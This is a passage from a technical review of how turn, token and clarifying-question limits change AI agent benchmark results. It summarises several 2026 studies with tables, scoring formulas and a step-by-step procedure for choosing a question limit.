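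The evidence that longer runs do harm is fairly good for tool use and weak elsewhere. Twelve of the 20 individual curves ended higher at the largest budget than at the smallest, and eight ended lower, four of them in tool use. This comparison is fairer than counting the curves that end below their highest point. Seventeen do, but about 16 would if every curve were flat and only noise moved it, because the last of five points would be the highest just a fifth of the time.

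Tool use may be more fragile because many of its tasks involve changing a database, and extra work can spoil a correct result. An agent that has correctly exchanged a customer's lamp may change the order again if it is then told to consider alternative approaches. The reasoning tasks don't have this risk, but they supply all the necessary documents at the start, so an agent has little new to find in extra turns.

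#### Tasks that flip between solved and unsolved

Li and colleagues saw the flipping described earlier when they followed ten randomly chosen tasks across the budgets. The published numbers for Qwen3-235B give some idea of how common it was. When the model's search budget rose from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens, it solved about four fewer tasks out of roughly 200. The margin of error for that step implies that about ten tasks changed, with around seven going from solved to unsolved and three from unsolved to solved.

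Some of these flips would happen by chance even at a fixed budget. To attribute flips to the longer budget, an evaluator would need to run the same tasks twice at one budget and count how many results flip between those runs.

### Why AISI's curves kept rising

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI found gains at much larger budgets, partly because they credited the best answer in each run, whereas Li and colleagues scored the answer the agent gave when its budget ran out. With extra turns, agents in both studies probably found some right answers and lost others, since AISI's solve rates also mostly fell under last-answer scoring. Best-answer scoring still counts the lost answers as correct.

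The two studies also measured budgets differently. AISI counted every token each time the model read it, while General AgentBench measured the length of the history at one moment. Suppose the tool descriptions take up 42,000 tokens, as in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, and each turn adds 2,500. After about 34 turns, the history reaches 128,000 tokens, and the model has read about 2.9 million tokens in total. AISI's largest budgets were 5 million to 100 million tokens.

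AISI's agents reached their largest budgets by continuing from a summary whenever their history passed 130,000 tokens. General AgentBench's search, coding and tool-use sweeps stopped at almost exactly that length, so they don't show how the agents would have done if they had continued with a shortened history. AISI's models were also stronger overall.

Forcing an agent to continue is also a different test from allowing it to. A higher cap doesn't affect an agent that stops by itself, whereas General AgentBench's harness made agents continue after they had decided to stop, with an instruction that could suggest their answer was wrong. AISI also invited its agents to continue, but those given no feedback could end the run by repeating their answer. If scores fall when agents are forced to continue, that is much stronger evidence against pushing agents to keep working than against giving them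 a higher cap.

### Picking the right answer from several attempts

Li and colleagues also tested parallel scaling, in which the same five models made up to four separate attempts at each task. They measured how often at least one attempt was correct, and whether the model could find it. In one method, the model compared two attempts at a time and kept the better one until a single attempt remained. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

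| Domain | One attempt | At least one of four correct | Model's choice from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | 25.2% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 58.7% | 42.7% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 66.4% | 52.2% |

Four attempts always contained more right answers than one, but the models captured only part of the improvement: almost two thirds in coding, about half in search, less than a quarter in reasoning and none in tool use. Li and colleagues call this shortfall the verification gap. It persisted when they gave two models 8 and 16 attempts.

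They also tried majority voting, but the version they used for coding isn't one a user could apply. They ran the benchmark's tests on every attempt and counted the task as solved if most attempts passed. A user who had those tests could pick an attempt that passed.

Results were generally worse when GPT-5 judged the models' work than when the models judged their own. Li and colleagues suggest that a model finds its own reasoning easier to assess. The judging instructions may also have made GPT-5 too strict, since they told it not to trust the answers too much. When DeepSeek-V3.2 made one attempt per search task, 26.6% of its answers were correct, but the score under GPT-5's judgments was only 8.5%.

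Results were better in *AgentVista* (2026), a test of agents on tasks that involve images. Gemini 3 Flash made 16 attempts at each task, then scored them and chose one. This raised accuracy from 21.1% with one attempt to 30.6%, while choosing at random did not improve it. The model still chose a wrong answer on some tasks where at least one of the 16 attempts was correct.

#### Voting on every action

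Shen and colleagues' comparison included voting on each action, which uses more compute per turn without adding turns. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, using up to 20 candidate actions at every step.

| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
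|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites, almost all the gain came from the first five candidates. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites, success fell each time the number of candidates rose, although these results come from one run per setting.

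Lee and colleagues think the fall probably came from split votes. Suppose 12 of 20 candidates search for the right product but word the search in three ways, with four votes each. A wrong action with five votes would then win. But the researchers used another model to group actions with the same meaning before counting, so split votes can explain the fall only if that grouping often failed.

Much of the extra sampling went to steps where the choice was obvious. Lee and colleagues measured agreement partly by the difference between the vote shares of the two most popular actions, Δ = p₁ − p₂. If ten votes split nine to one, this margin is 0.8, and ten more votes will rarely change the choice. If they split four, three and three, the margin is 0.1. Failed runs tended to have smaller margins, especially in later steps.

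Having the model reason about the candidates, instead of counting votes, raised Online-Mind2Web success from 20.2% to 27.4% with five candidates. But it sometimes overruled a correct choice that nearly all the candidates agreed on. Lee and colleagues added this reasoning only where the votes were divided, and got better results than majority voting with fewer tokens than uniform sampling.

### A plateau at ten tool calls

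*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varied a cap directly, without requiring agents to reach it. The benchmark has 102 research exercises, each a chain of questions about scientific papers. The agent has to find the papers, read particular figures and tables, and combine what it has learned to answer the last question. An exercise counts as a success only if every answer is right. GPT-5.2 did best among the agents, with 39.6%, compared with 85.1% for two experts with doctorates.

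The agent could make up to 5, 10 or 15 tool calls per question. Raising the cap from 5 to 10 increased success for the models tested and sharply reduced the share of failures caused by running out of steps. Raising it from 10 to 15 reduced that share only slightly and left success almost unchanged. Dong and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as misreading a figure or failing to combine evidence.

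The test's design also contributed to this plateau. Dong and colleagues turned off all tools for the last question, so agents had to rely on what they had already found. A higher cap could help on that question only by improving the evidence collected for earlier ones. GPT-5.2 answered 87.6% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59.4% of the last ones, and its success rate on whole exercises can't exceed 59.4%. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the last question, success rose substantially, so agents could still benefit from more tool use, but not from a higher cap on the earlier questions.

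### Judges that kept improving

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, found a more favorable curve for agents that judge other agents' work. The judge gets a record of an attempt and decides whether it succeeded. To check, the judge can search the web, inspect files and databases, or open the finished document. The benchmark contains 516 attempts and scores judges with F1, which combines precision (the share of attempts marked successful that did succeed) and recall (the share of successful attempts that the judge marked successful).

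Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 tools raised its F1 score from 64.5 to 77.3 out of 100. Shi and colleagues then varied its turn limit on several kinds of task. Scores rose with the limit on every kind, but the gains were largest at small limits. Extra turns helped most when the model judged work on Word documents and PowerPoint slides.

More thinking did not reliably improve scores. GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 72.4 at the low reasoning setting to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same with and without extended thinking.

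More turns may help a judge because it can learn something new from each check, such as opening another slide, without altering the finished work. A customer-support agent, by contrast, may undo its own work if it keeps acting. This could explain the contrast with General AgentBench's tool-use tasks, but the sweep used only one judge model.

### Finding the cause in the logs

A flat curve can have several causes that need different remedies. After checking that no hidden limit is ending the runs, an evaluator can look in the logs for four common causes: missing knowledge, repeated answers, interference from a long history, and failure to use the budget.

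#### Missing knowledge

An agent that lacks a necessary fact may try many reasonable approaches without producing the right answer. In that case, the fact never appears in the logs, even in the longest runs. EpiBench (Dong et al.) makes this easy to check because it lists the figures and tables needed for each question. An agent that never opened them failed to find the evidence, while one that opened the right figure and misread it had the information available but failed at perception.

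Gemini 2.5 Pro most often failed because it didn't find the right papers, while GPT-5.2 more often found them and then misread or misused the evidence. A larger budget might help an agent find the right papers if it tries new searches, but it helps less when the agent misreads or misuses them. To check whether a missing fact caused a failure, the evaluator can add the fact to the prompt, rerun the task and see whether the agent succeeds.

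#### The same answer again

Some agents settle on an answer and submit it several times, often with no new evidence in between. Most of AISI's runs without feedback on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam ended this way.

Starting a fresh attempt can help show why a model keeps repeating itself. If new attempts often succeed, the model had the ability but was stuck. If they reach the same wrong answer, the cause is more likely missing knowledge or a consistent misunderstanding of the task. Counting distinct answers is more informative than counting submissions, because a model can submit the same answer many times in different words.

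#### Interference from a long history

The clearest sign of interference is a correct answer that appears partway through a run and then disappears. An agent may also look up a fact already in its history or return to a plan it has already ruled out.

Li and colleagues blame interference for much of the decline in their curves, but their experiments give this explanation mixed support. In one variation, before each extra turn, the agent wrote a summary that replaced the raw history. This should have helped if length were the main problem, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool-use score still fell from 47.7% to 29.1% as the budget grew, about the same drop as without summaries. In another variation, the harness showed the agent the results of its work, such as failed tests or error messages. The score still fell, but by less, from 50.4% to 38.7%.

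Shortening the tool descriptions from 42,000 tokens to 24,000 also made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool-use score. These results suggest that the instruction to continue may have caused some of the harm attributed to the long history. Summaries can lose important details, though, so their failure to help doesn't rule out interference.

An evaluator can test whether a long history makes a model lose a right answer by taking a run that found the answer and later lost it. One copy continues from the point where the model found the answer, with the full history. Another continues with only the task, the answer and its evidence. Both get the same instruction to keep working. If the copy with the short history keeps the right answer more often over many runs, the long history is probably responsible.

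Li and colleagues compared scores on three standard tests of reading long documents with scores on General AgentBench and found mostly weak correlations, so these tests are a poor substitute for it.

#### Unused budget

When more turns don't help, the easiest cause to spot is that the agent stops with most of its budget left. Liu and colleagues at Google found this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. They also tested a version that showed the number of searches and page visits used and left after each tool response.

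| Search cap | Remaining budget shown | Searches used | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the cap from 30 searches to 100 added less than half a search per question. Accuracy still rose by about two points, possibly because the lower cap had cut off the 9% of runs that needed more. With a cap of 50, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit, and accuracy was 12.4%, almost the same as at 100.

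With the display and a cap of ten searches, the agent was as accurate as the ordinary agent with a cap of 100. It made only slightly more searches than it had without the display at the same cap, but it opened almost twice as many web pages. The display also came with advice, such as searching broadly while at least 70% of the budget remained and using one focused search when less than 30% was left. As in the customer-support test, either the numbers or the advice could explain the improvement. At a cap of 100, adding the display and advice raised BrowseComp accuracy by one to two points for each of three models.

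Liu and colleagues also tried forced continuation. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the harness sent it a message saying that it still had budget and should explore other sources. This continued until the agent had responded five times in a row without using a tool. The ordinary agent's results improved but soon levelled off. Adding the budget display brought further gains.

The full BATS system raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 24.6% with the same cap of 100 searches. It plans its searches, checks each proposed answer against the question, and starts again if a line of inquiry fails. The model could therefore do better with 100 searches than the ordinary agent's plateau of about 12.6%. However, BATS used an average of 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, 11 times as much as the ordinary agent.

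Showing agents their budget can also help when they would otherwise run out of calls. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, with caps of 50, 60 and 70 tool calls. Without a budget display, the agent solved 36.8%, 53.2% and 63.0% of the tasks, so extra calls were still helping substantially. With the display, it solved 55.4% at 50 calls and 70.0% at 70. At the 50-call cap, it made about 46 calls per task with or without the display, so the gain there didn't come from making more calls. The display probably helped it finish its repair before the run ended.

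## How many clarifying questions to allow

When Mei Kovacs's agent asked for her zip code, the question used one action, just as a database lookup did. But a question also takes a person's time, and the person may not know the answer. A customer asked a tenth question may guess or give up, unlike a database, which returns the same record however often an agent queries it. Evaluators should therefore limit questions separately from tool calls and weigh the benefit of each extra question against the burden on the user.

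### Simulated users

Most tests replace the person with a simulated user, like the language model that plays Mei. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) built 2,620 conversations that begin with a vague request. In one, the simulated user asks when a big game is coming up and withholds the details ("NBA", "Los Angeles", "Lakers" and "October") until the agent asks for them.

When a test uses a simulated user, the score depends on that user as well as the agent, and simulated users make mistakes. Gholami and colleagues had a model check 1,272 simulated messages for problems such as repetition or ignoring the conversation, and it flagged 43% of them. Rewriting those messages removed about 41% of the defects found by a separate automatic check, and human judges preferred the new version in 76 of 120 pairs. The most common problem flagged was formulaic wording, which the human judges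 didn't seem to mind, so the share of messages that could mislead an agent is probably well below 43%.

A simulated user can also be too helpful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask clarifying questions in τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. In early trials, the simulated customer treated vague questions, such as whether there was anything to add, as a cue to reveal the next detail, and the model soon learned to keep asking them. Deng and colleagues then trained it with a stricter customer who answers such questions with "No, that's all," but they still tested it with the cooperative one. Almost any extra question can draw useful information from a customer like that, so raising the question limit may keep improving success past the point where it would stop helping with real people.

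### One, two or three questions before a search

*Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) directly varies the number of clarifying questions. Its test set has 518 complete queries, developed from real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and each is paired with a vaguer version that leaves out details such as the time or place. In the paper's example, the complete query is for the best universities in Europe for a master's in AI, and the vague one is only for the best universities for AI.

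The model under test sees the vague query and writes exactly one, two or three questions. A second model plays the user. It sees the complete query and may answer only from what the query states, so it replies "unknown" to anything else. A third model rewrites the vague query using only the questions and answers, and a search agent named WebDancer researches the result. A judge then compares WebDancer's answer with a list of facts that WebDancer found when it researched the complete query. Each fact j has a weight wⱼ from 1 to 3, and the score is

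100 × Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where sⱼ is 1 if the answer contains the fact, 0.5 if it contains only part of it and 0 if it lacks it. Because the facts come from a single run, even a second run on the complete query might not score 100.

| Questions | GPT-5.2 score | ERNIE-4.5 score | GPT-5.2: no usable answer | ERNIE-4.5: no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4 | 19.4 | – | – |
| 1 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 61.8% | 68.0% |
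| 2 | 27.1 | 26.4 | 37.5% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 26.3 | 28.3 | 18.9% | 39.4% |

The last two columns give the share of queries for which every answer was "unknown". Of the seven models, GPT-5.2 scored highest with one question and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 scored highest with three. The seven models' average score rose from 19.4 with no questions to 24.3 with one, 26.4 with two and 26.9 with three, so each question added less than the one before. Some of the gain from the first question may come from rewriting the query, because the version with no questions skips that step.

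Questions that asked only about a place got the answer "unknown" most often. With one question allowed, this happened to between 75% and 87% of them, depending on the model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked such a question for almost half the queries. These rates measure what the written queries contain, so they may overstate how often people would be unable to answer. A real person can usually name their city when asked, even if they left it out of their query.

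### Did ERNIE really overtake GPT-5.2?

Huang, Xu and colleagues argue that testing models at only one question limit can mislead, because the ranking changed with the limit. But ERNIE leads by only 2.0 points at three questions, and the other six models are within a point of one another. The researchers calculated margins of error only for the one-question limit, where each model's gain over asking no questions has a margin of about 1.5 points. If the margin for the gap between two models at three questions is 1.5 to 2 points, ERNIE's lead is borderline. The highest of seven scores is also more likely to have benefited from chance.

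There is better evidence that ERNIE gained more from extra questions than GPT-5.2 did. ERNIE went from 3.0 points behind GPT-5.2 to 2.0 ahead, a change of about five points. On the same assumption, and treating the two gaps as independent, that change would have a margin of error of two to three points.

The judge is a more serious concern. ERNIE-4.5 also played the user, rewrote the queries, extracted the reference facts and judged the answers. With one question, GPT-5.2 stayed ahead of ERNIE when other models did the judging, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the judge:

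| Judge | No questions | ERNIE-4.5, one question | GPT-5.2, one question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 19.4 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT | 27.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude | 32.2 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 0.8 |

The ERNIE judge did not favor its own model here. But a three-point gap shrank to less than one point under another judge, so ERNIE's two-point lead at three questions could shrink too, and the check did not cover that case. Changing the judge also reduces the benefit of asking GPT-5.2's question, compared with asking none, from 7.0 points to between 2.1 and 2.4.

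ERNIE's lead is harder to explain because, with three questions, it obtained an average of only 0.85 usable answers per query, while GPT-5.2 obtained 1.25. ERNIE's answers may have been more useful, or the ERNIE rewriter may have handled them better. Someone could settle this without new searches by having the GPT and Claude judges score the existing three-question answers and calculating a margin for the difference on each query.

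The test also can't show which model is better at following up. Huang, Xu and colleagues suggest that larger limits reward good questions "across turns", but their prompt instructs the model to write all its questions before it sees any answers. The limit changed what models asked first. In its first question, ERNIE asked only about a place for 136 queries when it could ask one question, but for 54 when it could ask two. Scoring the first question of a three-question batch would therefore not reproduce the one-question result, so each limit needs its own runs.

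### Where extra questions stopped helping

Deng and colleagues tested much higher limits on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Their question-writing model works alongside the agent and can ask the customer a question after each tool call. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at middle limits, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. The decline was clearest on airline tasks.

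A limit of two questions brought no improvement, but success rose steadily between limits of 6 and 16. Above 16, conversations got longer but success did not increase. Deng and colleagues think the extra exchanges filled the history with irrelevant text and distracted the agent.

The exact peak is uncertain. The average gives the two kinds of task equal weight, so in a single run one airline task moves it by a percentage point. The agent was also weak, completing only 18% of tasks when the customer gave every detail in the first message and 21% when it asked for them. Getting the details gradually may have helped it, as Deng and colleagues suggest for the airline tasks, but the three-point difference could also be due to chance.

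When the trained model could decide for itself whether to ask, it asked very little. Its training reward measured how much an exchange helped a model predict the customer's true goal:

R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

Here G is the goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking her to confirm this scored −0.05, because her answer added nothing new. Asking how she wanted to pay scored 0.65, because she gave a gift card number. Asking no question scores zero, so the model learned to ask nothing rather than ask a pointless question.

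Training reduced the average number of questions per task from 4.2 to 1.3 and raised the success rate from 14.9% to 17.8%. Without any questions, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks, so the untrained model's questions did not help. With five different agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task.

#### Questions that users can't answer

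In April 2026, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) reported similar results for software repairs. They took bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-5 remove some of the details. A separate model then wrote a batch of questions, a simulated user answered them from the original report, and the agent began work. The results on 250 repairs were:

| Source of questions | Average number | Share answerable | Repairs solved |
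|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 33.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 36.9% | 35.6% |
| Clariti, a small trained model | 3.0 | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| No questions, original report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

Clariti did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to only three repairs, so the saving in questions is the more convincing result. GPT-5 probably got more answers per report (about 1.9, compared with 1.1 for Clariti) but made no more successful repairs. Clariti spent 26% of its questions on error messages and other signs of the failure, compared with 10% for GPT-5. In an earlier part of the study, this kind of information best predicted success, although the margins of error were wide.

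In a separate analysis of questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the share that the user could answer fell. Users can more easily supply something they can see or copy, such as an error log, than answer a question about the program's internal workings. But the models chose how many questions to ask. An especially vague report may prompt more questions and also make the problem harder to fix, so this pattern doesn't show what a stricter limit would do.

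Vijayvargiya and colleagues go further and argue that unanswerable questions harm the agent. When they trained a version of Clariti without the reward for answerable questions, it solved only 24.4% of the repairs. But 34.1% of its questions were answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions led to 29.6% of the repairs being solved. Something other than the share of unanswerable questions must explain much of the drop.

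The share of answerable questions also depends on a convenient definition, which counts a question as answerable if the original report contains the answer. A real user might be able to answer other questions by running a command and reporting the result, or might fail to answer some that the report covers because they have forgotten what they wrote.

### All at once or one at a time

Asking in sequence lets an agent use each answer to choose its next question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which the agent must guess whether an animal is a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Three questions can separate the four animals, namely whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. An agent that asks them in that order can stop after one question if the animal is a shark and after two if it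 is a dolphin. If the animals are equally likely, it needs 2.25 questions on average, whereas an agent that asks them all at once always uses three.

A fixed number of questions can also be more useful if the agent asks them one at a time. In one medical task, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. An agent that has to send two questions together must guess which examination to ask about.

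MT-InfoSeek, an August 2026 benchmark, has 5,251 problems in which some facts are missing. For most of them, the researchers know exactly which facts the model needs, so they can measure whether it gathered enough information separately from whether it answered correctly. In logic puzzles and problems about gene regulation, models often gathered more of the facts they needed when they spread the same number of questions over more turns.

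Grade-school mathematics was an exception. When models could ask for only one quantity per turn, they often stopped too early and guessed. With four quantities missing, gpt-oss-120B averaged 2.4 turns and gathered enough information in 60% of cases, while GPT-5 mini averaged 4.0 turns and did so in 99.8%. Every missing quantity in these problems is necessary, so the first answer does little to guide the next question, and asking the questions in a batch removes the chance to stop early.

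Models can stop asking questions too early or continue after they have enough information. In logic puzzles with two missing facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.8 turns and gathered enough information in 41% of cases. GPT-5 averaged 4.7 turns and gathered enough in 96% of cases, but in about 82% of cases it kept asking after it had enough. A strict limit would spare users some needless questions, but it could also stop GPT-5 before it had enough information.

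Huang, Zhang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, and a program supplies the answers in the logic and mathematics problems. Five separate questions would interrupt a person five times, while a form with five fields would interrupt them once. The evidence for asking in sequence is therefore strongest where one answer changes what the agent should ask next.

### How questions affect the person who answers

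Answering clarifying questions can change how carefully people check the result, even when answering is easy. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them answered two clarifying questions first, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommended one that fit that preference but would arrive after the installation deadline.

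| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed recommendations whose error the user pointed out | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct and flawed recommendations, so people mainly became more willing to accept whatever they received. They also felt better understood and more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant did not clearly change.

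People who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of recommendations with an error related to a question, compared with 43% when the error concerned something the assistant had not asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic feels settled once a person has answered a question about it. The recommendation also followed the preference the person had just expressed, which could also have made them more likely to accept it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

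These results imply a stricter standard for judging whether questions help. Suppose an assistant gives flawed answers at rate f₀ without questions and f₁ with them. Users then accept flawed answers at rates of 0.39f₀ and 0.52f₁, so asking questions reduces accepted flaws only if it cuts the rate of flawed answers by more than a quarter (f₁ < 0.75f₀). The true threshold could be quite different, because the acceptance rates come from one experiment with planted errors. A test with a simulated user does not measure this effect if it scores only the agent's answer.

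Participants generally said answering took little effort, but they were paid, and each question offered two ready-made options. Everyone in the second group answered exactly two questions, so the experiment can't show whether five would be more tiresome or reduce checking further.

### Choosing a limit and deciding when to ask

No single limit suits all these tasks. The third question added little on average in web search, while agents in the shop and airline tasks kept improving up to a limit of about 16. An evaluator can choose a limit for a particular use as follows:

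1. Define what the user knows. Give the simulated user a written brief that includes facts a real person would know even if they didn't mention them, and let it say "I don't know". Read a sample of its replies, and repeat part of the test with a stricter user who doesn't volunteer details.
2. Measure success with no questions, then with every detail supplied at the start. The difference is a rough guide to how much questions can add. It was 19 points for the software repairs but less than three for Deng and colleagues' main agent. If the difference is small, improving the agent will probably help more than allowing more questions.
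3. Test limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 on the same tasks, with fresh runs for each limit. Go higher if success is still rising at 5. If the agent normally rewrites the request after asking, have it do so at zero questions too.
4. At each limit above one, compare a single batch with questions asked in sequence. Record how many questions the agent asked, how many got a usable answer, and how often it stopped without the information it needed.
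5. Include complete requests that need no clarification. Any question whose answer is already in the request is wasted effort.
6. Compare the gain with the cost. If a success is worth V and a question costs the user c, a higher limit is worthwhile when V × (increase in success rate) is greater than c × (increase in the average number of questions asked). In the software test, Clariti's three questions added 14.4 percentage points. If a repair is worth $10, those questions pay for themselves as long as each one costs the user less than 48 cents of time.
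7. Try the best one or two limits with real people. Measure how long they take, how many give up, and how often they accept a flawed answer.

The chosen limit is a maximum, and the agent should often ask fewer questions. Before asking one, it should check whether a tool could supply the answer, as with Mei's order number. It should also consider whether different answers would lead to different actions, and whether the user is likely to know. If there is a 40% chance of a usable answer, and that answer would raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, asking raises the chance of success by four points on average.

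A question is worth more before an action that the agent can't undo. Mei's exchange can't be undone, so it could be worth using an extra question to confirm the choice of lamp, even when the agent is fairly sure. The agent should then check its final answer against all the user's requirements, especially those it asked about, because users are more likely to miss errors there.

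## What the curve reveals about recovery from mistakes

Suppose two new agents, A and B, attempt a task with six steps in a fixed order. Agent A gets each step right 70% of the time. A mistake uses up one turn, but the agent can always try the step again. Agent B gets each step right 90% of the time, but any mistake makes the task impossible to complete.

Agent A succeeds within T turns if at least six of its T tries are right. The number of right tries follows a binomial distribution, so its chance of success is the sum, over every k from 6 to T, of

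C(T, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ᵀ⁻ᵏ.

At eight turns, the chances of exactly six, seven and eight right tries are 29.6%, 19.8% and 5.8%, which add up to 55%. Agent B has to get all six steps right the first time, so its chance is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and extra turns don't change it.

| Budget | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 turns | 12% | 53% |
| 8 turns | 55% | 53% |
| 10 turns | 85% | 53% |
| 12 turns | 96% | 53% |

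A run can succeed in six turns only if it contains no mistakes, so A's 12% is its chance of a perfect run (0.7⁶). The 84 percentage points it gains by twelve turns all come from runs in which it made at least one mistake and corrected it. B's curve is flat because it either finishes in six turns or never finishes. Testing only at six turns would show B succeeding more than four times as often as A, while testing only at twelve would show A succeeding almost twice as often as B.

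*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the arithmetic used for agent B to real agents. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a person, doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent like B, which completes six steps 53% of the time, would complete twelve steps 28% of the time (0.53²).

Most agents fall between A and B, because they can fix some mistakes but not others. If an agent gets a step right with probability p and can retry after a share r of its mistakes, it eventually completes each step with probability p / (1 − (1 − p)r). Its curve for a six-step task levels off at that probability raised to the sixth power. If p is 70%, as it is for A, the plateau is 100% when every mistake is fixable, 78% when nine in ten are, and 31% when half are.

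The ability to fix mistakes matters more on longer tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate this with an agent that has a 3% chance of introducing an error at each step. An uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Over 100 steps, the agent's chance of avoiding irreversible failure is about 10% if it cannot correct errors, and about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an error.

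These calculations assume that a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely, which is often false. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that drop could come from harder edits failing first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives more direct evidence, since models became less accurate when the researchers put errors in the models' history. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models think before answering removed it, according to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). Where errors lead to more errors, a real agent's curve will rise more slowly than A's.

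### How training changed real curves

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues found that training can make an agent's curve steeper without improving its results at small budgets. They studied multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts whole tasks many times and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices from successful attempts. Their main models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open-weight models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters.

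The experiments used the FrozenLake grid game and three other kinds of task, and the prompt always stated the budget. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes a program, sees which tests fail and revises it. BFCL tests whether it can fulfil requests by calling tools, and InterCode-SQL tests whether it can write database queries. These are the results before and after training with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. A task counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

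| Task and full budget | Model | Untrained, 25% of budget | Trained, 25% of budget | Untrained, full budget | Trained, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 4B | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| | 8B | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 turns | 4B | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| | 8B | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| BFCL, 24 turns | 4B | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
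| | 8B | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 turns | 4B | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |
| | 8B | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

At a quarter of the budget, the trained model lost seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by small margins, and tied the other. It won all eight at half the budget and at the full budget. The quarter budget didn't make any DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL task impossible, because an agent could in principle solve each one in a single turn.

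Two other training methods avoided the problem on FrozenLake. With GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, the 4B model scored 38.4% at a quarter of the budget. With PPO, which trains a second model to estimate how promising each state is, it scored 38.5%. Both methods still fell behind the untrained model on DeepCoder-MT. GiGPO can make fewer comparisons there because attempts rarely produce the same unfinished program, whereas they often cross the same square of FrozenLake's small grid.

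### Better actions after an error

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the trained model makes better decisions in general or mainly after mistakes. They took equal numbers of intermediate states from both models' runs. At each state, they sampled 16 next actions from each model and averaged the scores.

On FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming the best possible play within the remaining budget. A discount of 0.95 per step makes a route worth 5% less for each extra move. On DeepCoder-MT, they scored each program by the share of tests it passed.

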